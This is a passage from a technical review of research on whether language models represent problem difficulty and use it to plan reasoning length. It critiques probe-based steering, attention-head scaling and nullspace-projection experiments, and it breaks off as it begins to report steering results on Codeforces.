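Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a separate probe for every layer and for each of the last few token positions of the prompt. They scored each probe by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the questions, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has been tested. They reported the best probe for each model. The best correlations were 0.88 for AMC problems, 0.81 for Codeforces problems and 0.58 for GSM8K. Choosing the best of many probes by their test scores slightly inflates these figures.

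Larger models did better, but only slowly. The gap to a perfect correlation shrank roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$1 - \rho = C\,N^{-a}$$

For AMC problems, $a$ was 0.045, so a model ten times as large closes about 10% of the remaining gap. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model used in the steering experiments, scored 0.82 on these problems, near the bottom of the range but still high.

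*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model difficulty more fairly by using both labels on the same AMC problems. Its probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate, so human difficulty does seem easier to read. Some of the gap may still be noise, because the paper estimated one model's success rates from only five attempts per problem.

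They also predicted human difficulty from the words in the question alone, reaching 0.72 to 0.74. The probe could therefore be detecting largely topic and wording, and a direction made from its weights may carry those too.

### From probe weights to a steering vector

Lugoloobi and Russell used the probe's weights $w$ as the direction. Adding $\alpha w$ to an activation changes the probe's prediction from $\hat{y}$ to

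$$\hat{y}' = \hat{y} + \alpha\,|w|^2$$

A positive $\alpha$ always raises the prediction, however the model responds. In the earlier toy example, $w$ = (0.8, 0.4) and $|w|^2$ = 0.8, so $\alpha = -3$ lowers a prediction of 3 to 0.6, below the bottom of the MATH scale. In a real model, the size of $w$ depends on the scale of the activations and on how strongly the fitting procedure penalises large weights. Lugoloobi and Russell do not report how far a coefficient of 3 moves the prediction, so we can't tell whether the change is small or extreme.

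Probe weights have another drawback as a steering direction. Suppose one coordinate of the activation holds difficulty plus some noise, and a second holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1). Adding these weights to the activation raises the first coordinate but also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with difficulty. If later layers use the second coordinate for something else, steering will disturb that use.

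### Shorter answers, more Python

Lugoloobi and Russell trained the probe on AMC problems and steered the model on MATH500, with coefficients from −3 to 3. They grouped the questions by the probe's predicted difficulty and measured how often the model's first answer was correct.

Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy in every group, with the largest gain at a coefficient of −3. It also shortened the responses and made the model write more Python. Steering towards "harder" lengthened the responses and lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions, although a coefficient of 1 raised accuracy on the hard ones.

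Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model specialised in mathematics, not a reasoning model. It has no separate chain of thought and no end-of-thinking token, so the lengths here are those of whole responses. Steering could not have changed them through the mechanism that ends a chain of thought.

### One word repeated to the limit

The paper's main example asks how many positive numbers there are if their sum is 96, the sum of their squares is 144 and the sum of their cubes is 216. The numbers must all equal 1.5, so there are 64. At −3, the model discusses the relevant inequality, writes some Python and answers 64. Both without steering and at +3, it repeats "legitim" until it reaches the token limit.

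In this example, steering towards "easier" turned a failed response into a successful one, and steering towards "harder" made no difference. Lugoloobi and Russell describe the repetition as hallucination and say that responses to most questions contain less text and more code at −3. They do not report how many responses reached the limit at each coefficient, although the length results depend on that number.

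If a share $q$ of responses run to a limit of $M$ tokens and the others average $m$ tokens, the overall average is

$$\bar{L} = (1-q)\,m + q\,M$$

*Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) reports an average of 552 tokens on MATH500 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which is a plausible value for $m$. Lugoloobi and Russell used a limit of 3,000 tokens when they evaluated this model during reinforcement learning, and they may have used the same limit in the steering runs. With $m$ = 550 and $M$ = 3,000, reducing runaway responses from 20% to 5% would cut the average from 1,040 tokens to about 670, even if the finished responses stayed the same length. If the model got 75% of finished responses right and no runaway ones, accuracy would rise from 60% to 71%. The 20%, 5% and 75% are invented, but the example shows that fewer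 runaway responses would be enough to produce both of the paper's main effects.

Published results show the same effect. In *GlyphBench* (2026), training reduced a model's average output from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, while the share of responses cut off at the 32K limit fell from 22.55% to 6.54%. If every truncated response was 32,000 tokens long, the finished ones averaged about 6,300 tokens before training and 6,000 after, so nearly all of the 36% reduction came from fewer responses hitting the limit. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes changes in the average response length of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model from the same family, mainly to the share of truncated responses.

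Average response length can also fall because the model gets more questions right. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that correct responses tend to be shorter than incorrect ones for three small reasoning models on MATH500.

Steering studies can check for runaway responses by separately reporting the average length of responses that finish. They can also screen out failures automatically. For example, *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) rejects outputs that end in a repeated segment or that reach the length limit while the model still assigns almost no probability to stopping.

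### Why difficulty can produce loops

Reasoning models often repeat themselves too, especially on harder problems. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if the same short passage appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model looped in 76% of responses and the distilled 32B model in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest.

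One proposed explanation is that a model can write longer responses to harder problems without planning their length. Suppose a small model learns from text that takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four other plausible ones, it gives each of the five a 14% probability, while restating the fact keeps its 30%. Under greedy decoding, the model therefore restates the fact, then faces the same choice and restates it again. Each repetition also makes the next one more likely. The correct step is harder to identify on a hard problem, so the model gets stuck repeating itself and its response gets longer.

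This fits the stopping hypothesis better than the control hypothesis. It also affects the interpretation of other experiments with small models, including the one by Sheng and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Pipis and colleagues found that looping becomes rarer as temperature rises, but that small models still write longer responses than larger ones after most of the loops have gone.

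The Phi-4 reasoning models are an exception to the link between difficulty and looping. They looped more on easy problems, often because they reached the answer and then kept writing that they were about to present it.

A difficulty direction could point partly towards a looping state. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate the hidden states of looping text from those of normal reasoning in two models, with at least 99% accuracy. If hard questions tend to produce activations closer to the looping state, a probe trained on difficulty could pick this up, and steering along its weights would make loops more or less likely. Measuring the angle between the probe's direction and the looping classifier's direction would be a simple test. Duan and colleagues also found that models start to repeat ideas in different words before they repeat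 text exactly, so a search for repeated strings will miss the beginning of many loops.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) confirms that strong steering can also cause repetition by itself. That could explain some of the long responses at +3, but not why the unsteered model repeats itself or why steering equally strongly in the other direction helps.

### Python as a rival explanation

The increase in Python may also help explain the higher accuracy. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B writes Python in 53.6% of its MATH500 responses, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output. It was right in 52.6% of responses with code and 17.2% of those without. The model might simply write less code on harder questions, so Shao and colleagues also forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy rose from 36.2% to 60.4%.

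So a vector that only made Python more likely could raise accuracy considerably. It might also shorten responses, if writing code keeps the model from repeating itself. The same opening sentence lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2% in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.8% to 8.2% in Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. If Python explains the benefit of steering towards "easier", the benefit may disappear or reverse in other models. Lugoloobi and Russell caution that their steering effects may be specific to this model.

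It is unclear how much Python could have helped in their setup, because their unsteered model was already much more accurate than the same model in *Spurious Rewards*. They report a starting accuracy of 64.7% on MATH500 in their reinforcement learning experiment, compared with 36.2% in *Spurious Rewards*. Different prompts may explain the gap, since Shao and colleagues found the 7B version very sensitive to the prompt.

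The MATH500 scores of this model family also rise for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Shao and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model can reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B can reconstruct only 3.8%. An accuracy gain on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a vector changed the model's estimate of a problem's difficulty.

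### No random direction

Like Sheng and colleagues, Lugoloobi and Russell did not include a matched control, even in the appendix. In an experiment on steering the events in stories, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that steering in a random direction made the targeted kind of event up to 7.8 percentage points less common.

The control matters even more when the unsteered model is stuck in a loop, because a small push in almost any direction might change one early word and put the response on a different path. Pushing equally hard towards "harder" did not help in the paper's example and reduced accuracy on many questions, so the sign of the vector matters and a purely random effect is unlikely. But the sign would matter just as much if the vector controlled the use of Python or repetition rather than difficulty. To separate these explanations, one could force the same Python opening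 at every coefficient and count only the responses that finish.

### Probes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also use training results to argue that the direction matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They fitted new probes after every training step. The probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while those for GSM8K's model-based difficulty got worse in early and middle layers, by up to 50%.

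Accuracy and probe quality could both drift during training for unrelated reasons, so the researchers removed the linear effect of training step from each. Better human-difficulty probes were still associated with higher accuracy, and better GSM8K probes with lower accuracy. The researchers suggest that training refines the model's representation of difficulty in ways that support effective reasoning. They also note that training and steering towards "easier" both increase the model's use of code.

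The evidence is only correlational and comes from a single training run. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. If accuracy and probe quality both rise quickly and then level off, subtracting a linear trend from each leaves similar curves that will still correlate. The training questions were also competition problems, which resemble AMC problems more than GSM8K problems.

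### A follow-up without steering

In the 2026 follow-up, Lugoloobi and colleagues measured response length in a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its outputs were longer on problems that people find harder, especially at high effort. They conclude that length reflects how hard a problem is for people rather than the model's own chance of failing.

Their data don't separate the two well, because length also rose as the model's success rate fell. A better test would compare problems that the model solves equally often but people find unequally hard. GPT-OSS-20B would also have been a better model to steer, since it writes long chains of thought and could use up to 131,072 tokens per response, but the follow-up contains no steering experiments.

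## Scaling the attention heads that respond to difficulty

The experiments so far added a vector to the whole residual stream. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, instead looked for the individual attention heads that produce the difficulty signal and scaled their output up or down. In their first test, making problems register as harder shortened the model's responses, the opposite of what the control hypothesis predicts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model gives up early on problems it finds hard. Their later tests, on three models and with controls, give this explanation little support. The direction of the effect differs between models, and scaling some control heads changes the difficulty probe's output at least as much as scaling the selected heads does.

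### A probe trained on GPT-4o's ratings

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict difficulty from the hidden state at the last token of the question, using problems from a dataset with difficulty levels from 3 to 9. They describe the levels as human annotations, but the levels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepMath-103K* that they prompted the model to rate each problem six times, following the Art of Problem Solving's guidelines, and averaged the ratings. They acknowledge that this could introduce bias.

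The easy and hard problems also come from different sources, so comparing level 9 with level 3 means comparing two sources as well. The core of the dataset is 95,000 problems at levels 5 to 9, mostly taken from discussions on Math StackExchange. He and colleagues added 8,000 problems at levels 3 to 5 from a separate dataset, SimpleRL. The topics differ too. One level 9 problem is to find how many non-isomorphic projective planes can be built on a countably infinite set, and a probe could score well just by recognising notation of that kind.

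### From a probe to a set of heads

To find the heads, Lee and colleagues worked in the last layer of the model. The hidden state there is a sum,

$$h = r + \sum_i W_i a_i + m$$

where $r$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $a_i$ is the output of head $i$, $W_i$ is that head's part of the output matrix, and $m$ is the output of the MLP. If the probe's weights are $w$, then head $i$ contributes

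$$g_i = w \cdot W_i a_i$$

to the predicted difficulty. They calculated this contribution for one head at a time and compared its average on hard problems with its average on easy ones:

$$S_i = \bar{g}_i^{\,\text{hard}} - \bar{g}_i^{\,\text{easy}}$$

Heads with large positive scores raise the prediction on hard problems, and heads with large negative scores lower it.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, has 28 attention heads in its last layer. Heads 10 to 13 responded to difficulty in the opposite way from heads 7, 8, 16 and 23. Lee and colleagues multiplied the output of one group by 0.1 and that of the other by 2.0, which raised the predicted difficulty. Swapping the factors lowered it. They take this as causal evidence that these heads specialise in detecting difficulty.

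The pattern was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where only head 14 clearly responded to hard problems. In DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, the head that had responded to easy problems reversed its role. Lee and colleagues suggest that training can change what a head does. However, DeepSeek built the distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not on the chat model, so the reversal may predate the reasoning training.

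### Why the probe was bound to move

Multiplying a head's output by $c$ changes the predicted difficulty by

$$\Delta\hat{y} = (c-1)\,g_i$$

apart from any knock-on effect through the MLP and the final rescaling step. This is simple arithmetic on the probe's own formula, and it holds whether or not the model uses difficulty for anything. Suppose three heads make these contributions:

| Head | $g$ on an easy question | $g$ on a hard question | Score | Scaled by | Change on the hard question |
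|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.5 | +1.3 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |

Scaling A and B after selecting them by their scores will raise the prediction on the hard question by 2.4 levels. The selection guarantees this rise, so we learn as little about the model's behaviour from it as from the earlier observation that adding a probe's weights raises the probe's output.

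On the easy question, the same intervention changes the prediction by only 0.02. Scaling a head strengthens or weakens its existing output, so it may not make an easy problem look hard.

Head C contributes the same amount to every question, so it carries no information about difficulty. Yet doubling it moves the prediction further than scaling A and B together. This matters for the controls in the revised version of the paper, where Lee and colleagues also scaled randomly chosen heads and heads with output norms similar to those of the selected heads. Several of these control heads moved the probe's prediction as much as the selected heads did, or more, although Lee and colleagues read the comparison as confirming that they had located the right heads.

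If scaling a control head can move the probe just as far, the movement can't show that the selected heads are special. Heads like C are one possible reason for the overlap, because heads matched by norm can still differ in how much of their output lies along $w$. Scaling any head in the layer might also move the probe through the MLP or the rescaling step. The scores may still correctly identify the heads that respond to difficulty, but the scaling experiment doesn't confirm this.

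A more specific test would insert a head's output from a hard question while the model processes an easy one. Inserting A's output would raise the prediction by 1.3, while inserting C's would not change it.

### Shorter in one model, longer in another

The effect on response length is more informative, because the way the heads were selected does not guarantee it. In the first test, Lee and colleagues made easier problems register as harder in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and counted output tokens. The average fell from 1,108 to 938 (about 15%) on problems below level 4.5, from 1,009 to 980 (about 3%) at level 4.5, and from 1,060 to 1,015 (about 4%) at level 5.

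As in Lugoloobi and Russell's experiment, a few runaway responses could account for the smaller reductions. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, for example, the average would fall by 30 tokens if one response in a hundred stopped at 1,000 instead of reaching the limit. That is about as much as it fell at level 4.5. Without intervention, average length also doesn't rise steadily with difficulty at these levels, so this may be a poor range for finding a link between the two.

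In the later tests, the sign of the effect differs between Qwen, the distilled model and Llama. The distilled model wrote 101 fewer tokens than it did when Lee and colleagues scaled norm-matched heads. Llama wrote 267 more tokens than it did with no intervention. The sizes of these effects can't be compared because their baselines differ. The comparison with norm-matched heads is better because it accounts for the effect of disturbing the layer at all. But 101 tokens is a small change, about 3% of the roughly 3,400 reasoning tokens that the same distilled model averaged on MATH500 in Sheng and colleagues' experiments.

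### What a last-layer head can affect

The location of these heads limits what the experiment can show about planning. The output of a transformer's last layer is normalised and then multiplied by the unembedding matrix to produce the logits for the next token (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026, *COMPASS*). Attention at later tokens can't read this output, because attention reads the inputs to each layer and the last layer's output is not an input to any layer. Whatever a last-layer head writes about difficulty can therefore influence the rest of the response only by changing which token the model chooses next.

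Scaling last-layer heads can't directly change a difficulty estimate stored in earlier layers. It can only influence individual word choices, including the choice to stop. A null or inconsistent result therefore doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere in the network, and a positive result would have fit the stopping hypothesis equally well.

This also suggests a simple reason for the inconsistent signs. A head's output raises some logits and lowers others, and the tokens it happens to favour may differ between models. Scaling the head could then lengthen responses in one model and shorten them in another without any change in how hard the problem seems. One could check this by calculating how much each head contributes to the stopping margin:

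$$\Delta m \approx \frac{(c-1)}{T}\,(u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{end}}) \cdot W_i a_i$$

where $u_{\text{best}}$ and $u_{\text{end}}$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the most likely other token and the token that ends the response, and the approximation ignores the rescaling step. If the selected heads lower this margin in the distilled model and raise it in Llama, difficulty need not come into the explanation.

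Dutta and colleagues choose heads by a similar calculation, and they show that choosing them by probe accuracy instead can lower the model's accuracy. They gave models a prompt asking for a short answer without explanation, and recorded each head's activation at the last token of the prompt. For each head, they subtracted the average activation on questions the model got wrong from the average on questions it got right. Most heads carried information about correctness. But when they steered the heads where probes decoded correctness best, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 40.8% to 23.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-4B.

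They then ranked heads by how far each head's correctness direction shifts the first token towards words that tend to begin correct answers. Steering the top-ranked heads raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 16 percentage points across three models. The steered models wrote short derivations, often beginning with "To", instead of bare answers.

Since the labels record the model's own success, this direction runs from questions hard for the model to questions easy for it. Steering towards "easier" therefore made responses longer, the same sign as Lee and colleagues' first result in Qwen. The likely reason is that the direction partly separates responses that work the problem out from responses that guess, which has little to do with perceived difficulty. Correct answers more often began with "To", as worked solutions do.

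### Do models give up on hard problems?

Lee and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct normally writes less on very hard problems too, and conclude that it tends to give up in advance instead of trying for longer. In their explanation, the responses become shorter because raising the perceived difficulty of an easy problem triggers the same behaviour.

They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi with more and more disks. Reasoning length rose with puzzle size at first, then began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed towards zero, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. The fall was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

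The earlier figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar fall in newer models. Those figures come from *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), which uses extremely hard problems. Level 0 problems have a known solution. Level 3 problems were unsolved when the benchmark's creators chose them, and the creators judged that solving one would be a major breakthrough. So the phenomenon Lee and colleagues describe does occur, but in both studies it occurs at or beyond the limit of what a model can do.

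They intervened on problems at the easy end of a difficulty scale that runs to 9. If response length rises with perceived difficulty and then falls, a moderate increase should lengthen the response to an easy problem. If length peaked at 7, for example, moving a problem from 4.5 to 6 would lengthen the response, and only a jump well past 7 could shorten it. The explanation therefore holds only if the intervention raises predicted difficulty enough to move easy problems past the peak.

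The Llama result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If models write less because a problem seems hard, the corresponding intervention in Llama should also have shortened responses, but it added 267 tokens. Llama's response length could peak at a higher difficulty, since Lee and colleagues found that some models keep writing more as difficulty rises. But the explanation would then fit either longer or shorter responses, and predicting which would require an independent measurement of each model's peak.

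Evidence from hard spatial puzzles suggests that when models openly give up, they usually do so late. *TopoBench* (2026) used a language model to label 900 reasoning traces from DeepSeek V3.2, which explicitly gave up in 464 of them. Those traces averaged 42,425 tokens, compared with 34,632 for other failures and 21,801 for correct answers. Harder puzzles produced both longer traces and more giving up, which explains some of the difference. But the shortest trace in which DeepSeek gave up was still 22,305 tokens long, so it never openly gave up in advance. The labelling would miss cases where a model cut its work short without saying so.

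A response can be 3% shorter because the Qwen model abandoned an attempt, skipped a check or used fewer words, so showing that it gave up would require reading what it wrote. Giving up should lower accuracy on problems the model normally solves and leave more solutions unfinished.

Lee and colleagues also cut Qwen's responses at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their length and applied the probe at each point. Predicted difficulty stayed roughly constant until the end, then dropped sharply. They interpret the drop as the model registering that it has solved the problem. The drop would be consistent with the stopping hypothesis if it came before the decision to stop, but five measurements per response are too few to tell which came first. The probe also gave higher predictions on tokens containing numbers, so part of the drop may be due to the kind of token that ends a response.

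### Where to cut, and what to compare with

Even a basic experiment on attention heads can have flaws that reverse its conclusion. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined the simplest version, which sets one head's output to zero. The experiments used GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads, and a task in which the model sees four words and then has to complete a repetition of them.

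The first problem is where the experimenter places the hook, the piece of code that changes an activation. Each transformer layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by the output matrix, which mixes them, so a hook placed after this step no longer acts on one head. Suppose two heads produce the values 2 and 1, and the output matrix turns them into their sum and their difference, (3, 1). Removing the first head before the mixing gives (1, −1), while zeroing the first number after the mixing gives (0, 1), which is not the result of removing either head.

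A replication has to scale the heads before their outputs are mixed, because Lee and colleagues' method scores each head separately at that point. Scaling after the mixing would test a different quantity from the one used to select the heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where each head has 128 values, a misplaced hook for "heads 10 to 13" would scale channels 1,280 to 1,791 of the mixed output. Huang found this mistake in existing code. Across the 144 heads in Huang's comparison, the effects measured with the misplaced hook had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

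Huang also shows how to make a control comparison precise. The procedure selects heads on one half of the examples and measures their effect on the other half. It then compares that effect with 1,000 random sets of heads, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as well as the selected set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

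In GPT-2, removing the five selected heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. No control set produced as large a drop as the selected heads, so $p$ was about 0.001.

Five control sets can establish little, because by the same formula the p-value can't fall below 1/6 even if the selected heads beat all of them. If two controls match or exceed the selected heads, it is 1/2. More controls would be easy to find for Qwen, since there are 125,970 ways to choose eight heads from the last layer without using any of the eight selected ones. Measuring how far each set moves the probe takes little computation, but measuring response length requires generating new responses for every set.

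A larger effect than matched controls still doesn't show what the selected heads do. Huang compared these heads' effect on copying with their effect on arithmetic. The evidence that they affected copying more was weak at first ($p$ = 0.078) and weaker in a larger rerun ($p$ = 0.274), though the difference was clear in a smaller model, DistilGPT2. The equivalent test for difficulty heads would measure whether scaling them changes the output of a difficulty probe more than the outputs of probes for topic or question length.

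A null result may also be misleading. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work showing that models often have several heads that do the same job, so removing one may change little while removing all of them changes a lot. Later components can also compensate for a missing head. This is less of a concern in the last layer, where only the MLP follows, but redundancy is still possible because the difficulty signal may already be in the residual stream before that layer.

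Kadem and Zheng also note that zeroing a head can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and that replacing its output with its average reduces this risk. Multiplying the output by 0.1 or 2.0 could also produce such activations. Using the average instead would remove each selected head's response to difficulty while keeping its usual contribution, and would barely change a head like C in the toy example. Sun and colleagues select heads linked to short reasoning rather than difficulty, and they edit the heads' weights instead of scaling their outputs.

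## Steering and erasing difficulty after length is regressed out

In the main null result, Gjølbye and colleagues steered DeepSeek's distilled 7B model along a difficulty direction, after using linear regression to remove the part of difficulty that goes with longer chains of thought. Reasoning length did not change, although Sheng and colleagues had changed it in the same model by adding the difference in activations between hard and easy questions. The separate-signals hypothesis predicts this null result, but steering too weakly, or along a direction that the model doesn't use, would also produce it.

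### Difficulty and the path of the hidden states

Only one of the four tests measures reasoning length. The others concern the path that the hidden states take during a chain of thought, which was the subject of the main study. Gjølbye and colleagues used 500 problems each from Codeforces, MATH and a set of logic puzzles, with their Rasch estimates as the difficulty labels. They recorded the residual stream every ten tokens as the models reasoned. For recorded states $h_0, \dots, h_T$, the directness of the path is

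$$D = \frac{|h_T - h_0|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_t - h_{t-1}|}$$

or the distance between the two ends divided by the distance travelled. A straight path scores 1.

Length alone lowers this score. In a random walk of $N$ steps, the distance travelled grows in proportion to $N$, but the distance from the start grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, so $D$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose a model takes 100 steps on an easy problem and 400 on a hard one. Random walks of those lengths would score about 0.10 and 0.05. If the actual scores are 0.10 and 0.07, the hard problem's path is less direct than the easy one's, but more direct than a random walk of the same length.

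To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on the logarithm of length and correlated the residuals with difficulty. On Codeforces, the correction changed the median correlation for six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41. For the ordinary models used as a comparison, the corrected median was near zero. In the distilled 7B model, the corrected correlation was 0.45 to 0.48 on Codeforces and 0.16 to 0.18 on MATH, depending on the layer. The four tests check whether the model's difficulty signal produces this correlation.

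### Building the direction

The probes read hidden states during the chain of thought, at five layers and ten evenly spaced points. At each combination of layer and point, the researchers averaged a problem's hidden state over repeated runs. They then regressed both the hidden states and the difficulty labels on trace length, and kept only the residuals:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i - a - b\,\ell_i, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - c - e\,\ell_i$$

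Here $\ell_i$ is the average trace length for problem $i$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted vectors, and $c$ and $e$ are fitted numbers. If problems with 10,000-token traces have a difficulty of 2 on average, a problem of that length with a difficulty of 2.5 gets the label +0.5. So the probe can only learn what distinguishes harder problems from easier ones with equally long traces.

The probe was a ridge regression, which minimises

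$$\sum_i \left(\tilde{y}_i - w \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda |w|^2$$

where $x_i$ is $\tilde{h}_i$ with each coordinate rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The penalty keeps the weights small. Gjølbye and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from seven values between 0.01 and 10,000, picking the one that predicted best in cross-validation. They took the layer and point with the best probe and converted its weights back to the original scale, dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation $s$:

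$$\hat{d} = \frac{w/s}{|w/s|}$$

This probe predicts difficulty fairly weakly. In the distilled 7B model, it explained 21.5% of the variance in length-adjusted difficulty on Codeforces and 29.5% on MATH. Five simple features of the prompt, including its length and the number of numerals, explained about 4% and 8%, respectively.

The direction $\hat{d}$ may still have a length component after length is regressed out of the data. The vector $b$ describes how the average hidden state shifts as chains get longer, so it is a kind of length direction, and the fitting procedure does not make $\hat{d}$ perpendicular to it. If $b$ = (1, 0) and $\hat{d}$ = (0.6, 0.8), a push of 1 along $\hat{d}$ also moves the state 0.6 along $b$. Removing that component would take a separate step, $\hat{d} - (\hat{d}\cdot\hat{b})\,\hat{b}$, where $\hat{b}$ is $b$ scaled to length 1. Any leftover component should have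 made it easier for steering to change length.

### Deleting difficulty from recorded states

In the nullspace projection test, Gjølbye and colleagues deleted the component along $\hat{d}$ from every recorded state and recalculated the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness. In the distilled 7B model, the correlation hardly changed. At layer 13 on Codeforces it was 0.4829 before and after the deletion, and the largest change at any of the five layers, on either Codeforces or MATH, was 0.02%. Deleting random directions had similarly small effects.

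To catch difficulty that was still readable from other directions, they also trained new probes and deleted their directions in rounds. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed this method, iterative nullspace projection, to remove attributes such as gender from text representations. Gjølbye and colleagues stopped when the probe explained less than 2% of the variance in difficulty:

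| | Codeforces | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Variance explained before | 21.5% | 29.5% |
| Variance explained after | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Correlation with directness before | 0.4829 | 0.1734 |
| Correlation with directness after | 0.4828 | 0.1737 |

These results are less decisive than they look. This model's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. If the path's movement were spread evenly over all of them, deleting one would remove about 0.03% of the squared length of every step and of the overall displacement, and deleting six would remove 0.17%. Directness is the ratio of the two, so it would barely change in either case. The tests could have found an effect only if a sizeable part of the path ran along the deleted directions, and they show that it doesn't.

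These tests can't show that difficulty has no influence on the path, because the researchers edited the recordings after the model had finished reasoning. Suppose an attention head reads difficulty from one coordinate and writes a large vector along another when the problem is hard. Difficulty then causes the movement along the second coordinate, but deleting the first from a recording leaves that movement in place. For the same reason, neither test can measure an effect on reasoning length, which was fixed when the model produced the recording. Testing either effect would require deleting the directions while the model is running.

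The erasure may also be incomplete, because Gjølbye and colleagues had at most 500 problems with which to find directions in 3,584 dimensions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tried to erase a single bit of information, stated in the prompt, from Gemma-2-9B's residual stream, which has the same width. With fewer examples than dimensions, a new probe still recovered the bit with a score of 0.727 after two rounds of erasure (0.5 is chance). With 4,000 examples, the score after two rounds was 0.600. At an earlier layer, even eight rounds fitted on 4,000 examples left the bit almost perfectly readable. The 1.2% that remained on Codeforces therefore shows only that a probe trained on these problems could find little more, and the model's states may still have contained difficulty. The researchers had also regressed length out of the labels, so the procedure never targeted the part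 of difficulty that goes with length.

### Mediation

The mediation test also uses recorded data. It asks how much of the link between difficulty and corrected directness runs through the difficulty that a probe can read at the prompt. If $c$ is the strength of the whole link and $c'$ its strength when the probe's reading is held fixed, the proportion mediated is

$$\frac{c - c'}{c}$$

The mediated share is 100% if the link disappears when the reading is held fixed, and 0% if the link doesn't change. Gjølbye and colleagues found −38% on Codeforces and −137% on MATH, so holding the reading fixed made the link 1.38 and 2.37 times as strong. They conclude that the encoding at the prompt does not mediate the link.

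The estimates are too imprecise for that. The researchers also divided the variance explained by the probe's reading by the variance explained by true difficulty. This ratio was 0.171 on Codeforces, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 3.159, and 5.048 on MATH, with an interval from 0.750 to 371.387. Both intervals include 1, the expected ratio if the reading explained directness as well as true difficulty does. A weak probe also biases the test towards finding no mediation, because a noisy reading of the model's own difficulty estimate would capture only part of that estimate's influence, even if the estimate determined the path completely.

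### Steering during the chain of thought

The steering test changes what the model does. At one layer, Gjølbye and colleagues added the direction at every step of the chain of thought, but not while the model wrote its final answer:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probe's training data along $\hat{d}$, so $\alpha = 1$ is a shift of one standard deviation. This makes the steering strength easier to interpret than in the experiments of Sheng and colleagues or Lugoloobi and Russell. Unlike those experiments, the test also has matched controls: a random direction and a direction orthogonal to $\hat{d}$, both with the same norm. These two controls are similar, because a random direction is already almost orthogonal to $\hat{d}$.

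Adding the same vector to every state does not by itself change directness at the steered layer, because directness depends only on the differences between successive states and between the first and last states. If steering does change directness there, it must have changed what the model computes or writes.

The results on Codeforces were:

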